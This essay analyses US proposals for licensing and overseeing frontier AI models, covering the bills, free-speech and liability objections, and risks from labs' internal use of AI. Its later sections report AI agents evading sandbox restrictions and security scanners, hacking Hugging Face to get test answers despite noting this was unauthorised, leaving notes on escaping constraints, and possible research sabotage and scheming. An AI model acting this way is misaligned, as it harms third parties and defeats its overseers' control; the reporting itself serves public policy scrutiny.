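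Automated AI research fits the test worst. A model that helps build a more capable successor might contribute to a catastrophe two generations later, without any single step looking imminent. Anthropic's June framework lists automated research as one of its four risks, but neither the leaked draft nor the FRONTIER Act includes it among the dangers that can justify a block. Both would let the government halt internal use, but perhaps not because of automated research, the risk of internal use that worries people most.

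Thezvi objects that the harm thresholds would have missed the July escape in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. This objection doesn't apply to reporting under the FRONTIER Act, which would require a developer to report any loss of control within 72 hours, however small the harm. Cimino says Anthropic's draft also covers escapes like this one. The objection does apply to Anthropic's June framework, which required a report only if the loss of control caused death or injury. It also partly applies to blocking, because officials would have had to show that the next escape might be vastly worse before they could stop the models.

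Cimino replies that Anthropic took its thresholds from existing California law and is willing to revisit them. He says a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, but accepts that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but thinks limiting the shutdown power might make sense if one doesn't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. Anthropic has had obvious reasons for such distrust since June.

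But that distrust is more a reason to involve a judge quickly than to wait for one before acting. Thezvi wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later. ARI's 72-hour order does this and still puts the evidence before a court within days. That seems a better compromise than the FRONTIER Act's long wait for judicial review or Anthropic's requirement to persuade a judge first.

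ARI also sets a demanding test for emergencies, but it would rely on that test less often. Each developer's safety framework would have to include conditions for stopping work, and if regulators and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would pause until they settled it. An "imminent" test is reasonable for emergency powers, but it causes problems when a law has no easier way to stop a model that has failed its evaluation.

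### Who chooses the tester

A government that doesn't review every model needs somebody to warn it about the dangerous ones. Under Anthropic's draft, that would be an evaluator whom the developer chose and might be paying. Bullock pointed out that the draft doesn't require these evaluators to have a government licence. Without licensing, he expects them to compete by offering labs the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic's framework warned of "evaluator shopping" in June and suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Cimino says the company is still considering how to prevent this shopping.

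The FRONTIER Act does better, because the Commerce Department would license evaluators and check their independence. The department would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. But the developer would still choose which licensed evaluator to hire. The Act would also protect evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so an evaluator that was only careless would at most lose its licence.

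ARI accepts that some protection may help new evaluators get started, but would remove it once the public depends on their work. Developers' fees would go into a fund run by the regulator, no evaluator could earn too much of its income from one developer, and evaluators would rotate. In the final phase, each developer would choose one evaluator for each type of risk and the government would assign another. This is the most convincing answer to evaluator shopping, but the government would have to do all the testing itself until a private market developed, and CAISI's small budget wouldn't cover much of that work.

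### What happens to state law

Most of these plans include preemption, meaning that federal law would override some state rules. This is a large part of their appeal to companies, which would otherwise have to follow different rules in California, New York and Illinois. Under OpenAI's approach, which it calls "reverse federalism," states try out the rules, Congress adopts the common elements, and federal law then replaces the state versions.

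The discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws on AI model development, Grande (2026) reported in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Opposition came from the right as well as the left. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preempting state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

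The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced is narrower. It would bar states from imposing their own requirements that developers disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws, and their attorneys general could sue under parts of the federal Act. But the auditing clause would also bar states from requiring developers to get certification or "other approval" before training or releasing a model, if the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. The Act would therefore stop states from creating their own licensing regimes without creating a federal one.

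Calvin thinks one clause in Anthropic's draft would stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe, leaving only the federal government able to do so. Because the federal bar is high, he argues, the public would be less safe than under existing law. If he has read the clause correctly, his objection is serious, because one weak power would replace several others. The clause also conflicts with the June framework, in which Anthropic said that Congress should not override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures. Cimino has promised to revise the language so that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and ensuring that labs can shut their models down, and he says the draft already preserves state liability law.

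ARI would let a company satisfy a state rule by following an equally protective federal one, while stricter state rules would stay in force. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a federal law that doesn't meet ARI's minimum conditions should not override any state law. Companies would still face more than one set of rules, but states could still act if the federal government had the power to block a model and chose not to use it.

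### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these proposals has become law. The FRONTIER Act had not yet had a committee hearing in September, and it will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, and Trahan will then be in the House majority. The Senate negotiators had not released a text by mid-September. Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate, so any new draft will probably give more weight to Klobuchar's demand that government experts help test the models. Anthropic's draft has no known sponsor.

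The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is at an even earlier stage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* says only that Congress is working on a plan to require kill switches on the most powerful models. The act would complement a power to block, since an order to stop a model achieves little if the developer can't carry it out. On 20 September an automated kill switch failed at OpenAI, and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

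Bullock argued in October that new bills should go beyond the FRONTIER Act because the political mood had shifted so far towards safety since July. He expects more ambitious bills that would place auditors permanently inside the labs. In September, Amodei called for evaluators with permanent access, and by November he was also proposing a waiting period before labs use new models for research. Any bill would still need the signature of Trump, who told the United Nations in September that warnings about AI safety were a "hoax".

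## The case against licensing

Few of the best-known critics of licensing deny that frontier models can be dangerous, but they object to making companies ask for permission. Several were responding to Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, who said in the spring of 2026 that the administration was studying an order requiring advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, and the American Enterprise Institute's Daniel Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, both call the worries behind the idea legitimate. Some of the critics' arguments would apply even to a well-drafted statute, while others apply only to one that is carelessly drafted or vulnerable to political pressure.

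### What regulators don't know

Lyons starts from the difference between risk and uncertainty. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so a trial can estimate how often the drug will harm patients. A model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters and an almost unlimited range of requests, so nobody can list everything that might go wrong or estimate how likely it is. He gives the example of hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false, and doubts that officials could certify a model as safe if its own developers can't eliminate this. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, also conclude that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI badly if applied simplistically.

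Dean Ball, Ramakrishnan's co-author, makes a more practical version of the argument. EconTalk (2026) introduced him as the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In *What Should Be Done*, a late June essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved. Nobody he knew in the administration had worked on frontier AI. Officials had hired somebody with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI and fired him within days. Ball (who disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI) also thinks that developers learn which safeguards work mainly by watching large numbers of people use a model, and that a long wait for permission delays this learning. Helen Toner of Georgetown University similarly told Politico that barriers to release lengthen the time a company has an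 advanced model that outside experts can't examine.

Supporters of oversight agree about the shortage of expertise but think money can fix it. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) reports that companies own nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and hire nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs. She wants governments and philanthropists to fund a network of independent testing institutes. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting and puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which he considers too small for the job.

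More money wouldn't remove the uncertainty Lyons describes, but that uncertainty is a weak argument for leaving the decision to developers. If they can't predict what their models will do, their judgement that a model is ready also deserves some suspicion. Hallucination is also a poor test case, because a frontier licence would concern a few catastrophic abilities. Testers can check whether a model writes working attack code without predicting every answer it will give.

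The knowledge objection therefore defeats any licence that claims to certify a model as safe in general. It is also a strong objection to a licence to train, because a regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, however many staff it hires. It is a weaker objection to a narrower licence to release a model, where it is mainly a reason to hire testers before licensing begins.

### Start-ups and open weights

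Lyons also argues that licences protect the companies that already have them. Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of tests and paperwork much more easily than a start-up, so he thinks economists had little reason to be surprised when Altman asked for licensing in 2023. He quotes the economist Harold Demsetz, who said utilities had often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition". Lyons adds that companies would make their products more alike to meet the same requirements.

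In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) explains how regulatory capture can happen without corruption. Companies know far more about their technology than their regulator does, so officials come to rely on them and gradually adopt their view of what is reasonable. Ball worries less about AI companies, since he thinks technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. He is more concerned about doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies, whose work AI threatens. A single agency with power over general-purpose models would give all of them one place to lobby. They might, for instance, ask it to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their profession.

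A high threshold would address much of this. A start-up that can't afford a compliance team can't afford a frontier training run either, and the FRONTIER Act's toughest tests would apply only to companies with billions in revenue. Congress could also confine the agency to a short list of catastrophic harms, so lawyers and doctors would have little to ask it for. But a fixed threshold would soon go out of date. Ball estimates that an expensive capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. A growing lab would also have to pay for compliance before it had a frontier model to sell. These are design problems, as is ControlAI's very low compute threshold.

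Open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to download, have a more serious objection. After release, they can't monitor what users ask, withdraw the model if they discover a problem, or stop people from removing its safeguards. If a release licence required those abilities, no open-weight developer could qualify, even if the rule didn't mention open models.

If licensing restricted open models, the loss could be considerable. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that open models increase competition and particularly help non-profits like the institute. Even the Bureau of Industry and Security judged in its Diffusion Rule that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*). Ball thought the same of open frontier models in 2025, but warned that the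 balance could change.

Castro adds that American restrictions would leave foreign open-weight models online, where determined attackers could still get them. Lawfare reports that the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic shut off its models in June, and promoted it as a model any business could download and run on its own hardware. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the order probably affected its marketing more than its plans.

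The best reply is to judge each open model by what it would add to those that people can already download. Under that test, a developer some way behind the frontier would usually get its licence, and the regulator would refuse only a model that gave attackers something new. But an open model at the frontier might fail however careful its developer had been, because nobody can recall it once it is published. For those models, requiring a licence may amount to a ban on publication, and better drafting can't change that. Whether such a ban is justified depends on how dangerous the model is.

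### Permission in exchange for loyalty

Castro expects technical decisions to become political once a company needs permission to release a model. He asks readers to imagine Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon if the government could also have held up all the company's commercial launches. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how the conditions for release might change between administrations. One might ask a developer to show that its model won't help build a cyberweapon, and a later one might ask the developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X".

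SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* argues that this began with Fable 5, which returned in July with new refusal thresholds that the Commerce Department had privately reviewed. The episode shows that the government can influence what a model refuses to answer without publishing a standard. It isn't evidence of political censorship, since the new classifier was designed to block a hacking technique.

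Several critics of licensing also make the best argument for it. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, expects a licensing agency to punish companies the government dislikes, and says the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has imposed extra reviews on drugs for political reasons. But he considers the improvised regime of June worse, because an agency under a statute would at least have to publish its reasons and hear appeals. He therefore wants Congress to write a statute limited to significant risks.

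Neil Chilson, the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy and a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, said much the same when the White House stopped Anthropic from expanding access to Mythos. According to thezvi, he warned that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Ball points out that the law lists the grounds on which the FDA may reject a drug. The agency must explain a rejection in writing, and the company can appeal, eventually to a court. Ball wants Congress to restrain officials in a similar way, though he doesn't want an FDA for AI.

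Procedural rules protect a company well against an unjustified refusal, but much less against delay. Ball notes that a developer earns back a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. A hostile agency could therefore do a lot of damage by asking for another round of tests. By the time a judge ordered it to decide, the model might be out of date. Congress could set a deadline after which the application counts as granted, but then an overworked agency would let unexamined models through. Delay is therefore an objection to licensing itself, whereas the fear of political refusals is mostly a reason to write the statute well.

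### Is a licence a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a government order or rule that blocks expression in advance, for instance by requiring approval first. American courts are much more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Castro thinks AI models are closer to publications than to drugs, and notes that even the narrow rule requiring former national security officials to submit their books for review has caused years of disputes.

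The First Amendment allows some permits that affect speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censorship systems to provide a quick decision and prompt access to a court, and to put the burden of proof on the censor. The last requirement is a problem for AI licensing, because licensing normally makes the applicant prove its case. But in 2002 the Court held that a city could require permits for large gatherings in a park without these safeguards, because the rule had nothing to do with what people said there.

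A court would look closely at what an AI licence regulates. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) distinguishes rules that target a viewpoint, rules that target a subject and rules that ignore content. He argues that all three may raise serious constitutional issues if they affect human speakers, readers or listeners, even though the AI isn't human. Rules that ignore content are the easiest to defend, while a rule based on content normally has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

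A licence to train is probably the safest kind. It can apply to any very large computing run and set security conditions, whatever the finished model might say. Opponents could compare it to a licence to own a printing press, which would obviously threaten the press. That comparison would be convincing if officials rejected a run because they disliked the opinions in its training data. But a licence based on security would leave engineers free to publish and discuss their code.

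**A licence to serve a model**, meaning to let customers use it on the company's own computers, affects what people can read. FIRE, a free-speech group, describes AI as another medium for expression and warns that without constitutional protection officials could dictate a model's answers. Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs aren't protected speech, and disagrees with scholars who treat them as the programmers' speech. Even if he is right, readers have rights of their own, and the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. Courts would probably strike down a licence condition against "misinformation". A requirement to refuse to give instructions for making a virus also concerns content, but the government has a far stronger reason for it. In 2010 the Supreme Court let Congress prohibit training for terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution, without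 proof that an attack was imminent.

**A licence to publish weights** looks more like a restraint on publishing. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue", in a comment that Lawfare quotes. The digital-rights group EFF cites its 1990s lawsuits against export controls on encryption software, which helped establish that "code is speech". In the best known of them, a federal appeals court protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, although the court later withdrew the opinion. People don't exchange ideas by reading weights. Another appeals court ruled in 2001 that code can be speech but the law can still restrict it because of what it does, which in that case was unlocking DVDs. The Supreme Court hasn't decided how these principles apply to weights, so a licence to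 publish them would end up in court.

**Limits on research** are hardest to defend when they stop scientists from publishing what they know. Judges have required evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable harm before allowing that. In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A ban on using AI models to run experiments is easier to defend, because it restricts what a lab does with its computers and leaves researchers free to describe their ideas.

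*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) examines model licensing and the classification of AI research, and concludes that the First Amendment may protect algorithms or outputs without ruling out regulation. That seems right for licences to train or serve a model, where the constitutional objection mostly affects how the rules should be written. The objection is close to decisive against a general requirement for a permit to publish research.

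### Lawsuits, insurance and private certifiers

Lyons would rely on companies to police themselves and on lawsuits to punish those that don't. Anthropic discovered the danger of Mythos in its own tests and restricted the model, though no law required it to. He thinks the industry would gradually learn from court cases which design choices cause injuries, and could base its standards on what it learned.

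Events in the months after he wrote weakened this argument. By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and even Britain's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026). They deserve credit for disclosing the failures, but self-policing hadn't prevented them. Lawsuits also can't make a company pay more than it is worth.

Ball, who opposes a central regulator, doesn't trust lawsuits to govern frontier development either. Only about half of the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and many others unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that ran partly on an Anthropic model. If the agent hurt somebody,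 Anthropic would be the obvious target, however little it had contributed to the harm.

He compares AI developers to telephone companies, which victims can't sue when a fraudster uses the phone. The comparison gets weaker as models carry out more of the fraud themselves, since an AI agent might choose the victims and write the script.

Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that insurance can't replace liability. An insurer could charge careless labs more, but a lab that nobody can sue has little reason to buy liability insurance.

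Ball's alternative is to offer developers protection from some lawsuits if they accept private oversight. It would work like this:

1. A government commission licenses several private certifiers after checking their technical competence and their independence from the industry.
2. A developer may choose one of them. The certifier publishes security and safety standards and audits the developer every year.
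3. While the developer is certified, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model can't sue it for damages. The protection doesn't cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a model that escapes during internal use.
4. The certifier can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks its standards, and the commission can close down a negligent certifier.

The obvious weakness is that developers would look for the most lenient certifier. Ball answers that when a certifier loses its licence, all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient certifier, and B's badly supervised model causes a disaster. The commission revokes the certifier's licence, and A can be sued too, even though its models harmed nobody. A therefore has a reason to avoid a careless certifier.

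This threat works only if companies believe the commission would carry it out. If the three largest labs shared a certifier, closing it would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, and officials might well hesitate. The penalty would also usually come after the disaster. Someone injured through a customer's misuse would often have nobody to sue who could pay. Ball suggests limiting full protection to smaller incidents, perhaps those causing less than $500 million in damage. Above that, courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, but victims could try to prove otherwise.

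Private certification also raises the free-speech problem. The Cato Institute warns that aggressive audits and high compliance costs could push developers to block lawful speech. The institute would limit the standards to a short list of catastrophic harms.

By June 2026 Ball was willing to consider making certification compulsory for the largest labs. He conceded that the auditors would at first mostly check whether labs follow their own safety frameworks, because nobody else yet knows how to write better ones. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* goes further and proposes a government licence that depends on audits by approved private firms. Either version could pay for better experts than a federal agency can hire. But a certificate that a lab must have to operate is a developer licence, and companies could still lobby the commission that approves the certifiers,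 or come into conflict with it.

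## Risks from internal use, and what current law requires

If a law required a license only to release a model, a company could still use the model on its own computers to write code, run experiments and train a successor while its application was pending, and even after it was refused.

Observers noticed this gap in June, while Fable 5 was offline. Ball assumed that American labs would release nothing new until the government had settled the dispute. The economist Kevin Bryan replied that development, unlike release, wasn't frozen. Ball agreed and thought it might go faster, presumably because computing power that no longer served customers could go to research. The order didn't stop Anthropic from training other models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training an unreleased model, codenamed Model 2, in July.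 The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has no plans to release it.

Labs already have reasons to keep their best models private. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers at these companies. A lab that automates their work can extend its lead, then use the resulting models to extend it further. Keeping a model private also hides the lab's progress from competitors. A strict release licence would add another reason, since a private model would need no tests or approval. But labs need customers' money to pay for chips, so most could hardly stop selling models altogether. They could more easily sell an older model and keep the newest one for research.

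### Models that act against instructions

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge.

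OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a milder failure. Staff had told an unreleased model to post its benchmark results only on the company's internal Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its environment, then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner and said openly that it was doing so.

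OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. When it replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and everything they missed was minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The episode suggests that careful internal use can reveal problems before release, which is a reason not to prohibit it entirely. But OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose the GitHub incident, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

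### The intrusion at Hugging Face

One day after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. Some of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, but most came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The company had missed several chances to stop the agents. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

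- Late May: an internal team saw agents reaching the open internet from an environment that should have been closed.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
- 5 to 8 July: after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing. The agents regained internet access by 8 July.
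- 10 to 13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to their test.
- 16 July: Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion itself, disclosed it publicly.
- 19 to 21 July: another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. They also affected two other technology companies, according to The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected.

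The agents seem to have been trying to pass a test rather than to gain freedom or power. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, but continued. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found that the agents evaded automated security checks but put less effort into avoiding humans.

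OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", locked away the research model's weights and delayed some of its largest training runs. A rule on releasing models would not have prevented the incident, because OpenAI never planned to release the model responsible. Requiring a licence for internal use might not have prevented it either if safety testing were exempt, because the agents escaped during a safety test.

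Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the incident was like a new aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment.

### Sabotage of research

A model that helps with research could do harm without leaving the company's network. It might change a few numbers, hide an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards unproductive work. It could also pass its faults on to its successor by altering the code or data used in training. Stix and colleagues worry particularly about "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue goals that their developers don't share. A lab might unknowingly use such a system to check whether other models are safe.

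Researchers may struggle to detect sabotage because they don't know the right answer in advance. An experiment can also fail because of an honest mistake or a bad idea.

Opportunities for sabotage are growing quickly. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote over 80 percent of its code. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. People can't read all of that code closely, so labs increasingly use other AI models to check it.

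None of the incidents described here involved a model deliberately corrupting its successor's training, but there are some worrying signs. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. Models can also benefit from earlier misbehaviour without any of them planning it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in a separate test, another unreleased OpenAI model found part of a digital key left behind by earlier agents and used it to create an administrator login.

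Monitoring reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in March and, with a Redwood employee, OpenAI's in October. Each test took three weeks and revealed several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

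### Misuse by insiders and theft

Labs need versions of their models that don't refuse dangerous requests, because testers can't measure what a model can do if it refuses to try. A malicious employee could use such a version to plan a cyberattack or get help with a weapon, or could try to send a model's weights to a foreign government. Before release, the company has no public users to protect against, so it may be tempted to run a new model with fewer filters than the released version will have.

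From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon didn't run on contractors' conversations with the models, of which there were 133 million. That figure shows that access before or outside release can extend far beyond a small team of trusted researchers, though it doesn't show that anybody misused a model.

An outsider could also steal the weights and use the model without its safeguards. Refusing permission to release the model would not stop the thief from using it. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems while it delayed its next model this autumn, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Many may have been trivial, but a few serious ones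 would be enough for a determined attacker.

A sufficiently capable model might also copy itself to a server outside the company's control. OpenAI's agents reached outside servers in July, though OpenAI's account doesn't describe them copying the model's weights there. Keeping the weights separate from the systems where agents work is therefore an important safeguard, even if the company never releases the model.

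### How much AI speeds up Anthropic

Internal use matters more for licensing if AI does more than save engineers some typing. The best public evidence that it does is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November.

METR's researchers worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They saw internal benchmark scores, data on training and computing power, and results from unreleased models. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Their main measure was an index that Anthropic uses to combine scores on many benchmarks. They compared the index's rate of increase since October 2025 with its earlier rate.

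It had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking the other evidence into account, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised its researchers. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. They roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

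The finding has several limits. The index measures well-specified tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster. METR studied only one company. The most serious problem is that Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said publishing the details could give competitors a roadmap for going faster, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

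Informal polls are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight because employees answered quickly and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

In July METR (2026) estimated the effect from code instead. Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but they also do work other than coding. METR's economic model accounts for this and for how people reallocate their time once AI speeds up coding. In its simplest version, if coding originally took a share β of a researcher's time, total output rises by a factor of 8^β. If β were one third, output would double. METR found that the result changes little if coding is a somewhat better or worse substitute for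 other work. The estimate still assumes that eight times as much code is eight times as useful, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs than people do.

Anthropic was more cautious in August, saying that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). METR attributed only part of the doubling to AI and used data from later months, so the two findings are closer than they look. METR still concluded that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration.

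People still direct most of this research. METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but staff described signs that this could change soon. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

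METR's report is good evidence that AI has substantially sped up Anthropic's work, but much weaker evidence for any exact multiple. Even a speedup at the low end of the estimates matters for licensing, because a regulator that controlled only the release of models would have no say over a lab's internal use of AI to develop the next model sooner.

### Power that outsiders can't observe

The METR assessment also gives a rare measurement of the gap between internal and public models. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. The estimate rose to 1.9 once METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Besides Model 2, these included Model 3, which finished training in August or September, and Model 4, which finished in September or October. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace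 hadn't changed. According to thezvi, somebody who looked only at public models could still argue this.

This means that officials who judge the frontier by the models on sale will underestimate how capable the best models are and how fast they are improving. It doesn't establish how many months the public is behind, and other labs may have larger or smaller gaps.

Stix and colleagues fear that a company could use this advantage to gain economic and political power before anyone outside noticed. In their most extreme scenario, AI improves itself so quickly inside one company that democratic institutions can't respond. This is the most speculative of the risks from internal use, and there is little evidence so far that a lab has used a hidden model in this way. However, outsiders would struggle to find out if one had. METR could examine Anthropic's progress only because the company invited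 it.

### What state laws require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the main American law in force on internal use. A developer must publish how it approaches "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". Before it uses a model extensively inside the company, it must also review whether its safeguards are adequate.

The largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but companies opposed this requirement and legislators dropped it. Transformer reports that a single AI adviser has the job of reviewing the assessments. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, points out that the law sets no minimum standard for the safety practices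 that companies describe.

The state attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. A company that promises very little in its framework therefore faces little risk of this fine. The law does not let officials block a company's internal use of a model on the grounds that they find its assessment unconvincing.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has nearly the same wording on internal use as California's law. It may become stricter, because the state's Department of Financial Services can issue regulations and could in theory specify what companies must report. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring outside auditors, from January 2028, to check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, though not whether the plan is adequate. According to CSIS, California and New York considered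 requiring outside evaluations but dropped the requirement before their bills became law.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wrote that the Hugging Face intrusion also seemingly wouldn't qualify as a reportable incident under any of the three laws. SB 53 covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and the intrusion caused neither. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI could have disputed whether each of those conditions was met. It disclosed the incident anyway, and state officials then used ordinary legal powers. Fifteen states told the company to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena.

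### The EU AI Act and models never sold

The European Union's AI Act places stronger duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Under Article 55, these providers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model and its infrastructure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. But The Next Web notes that these duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI never sold the research model behind most of the intrusion.

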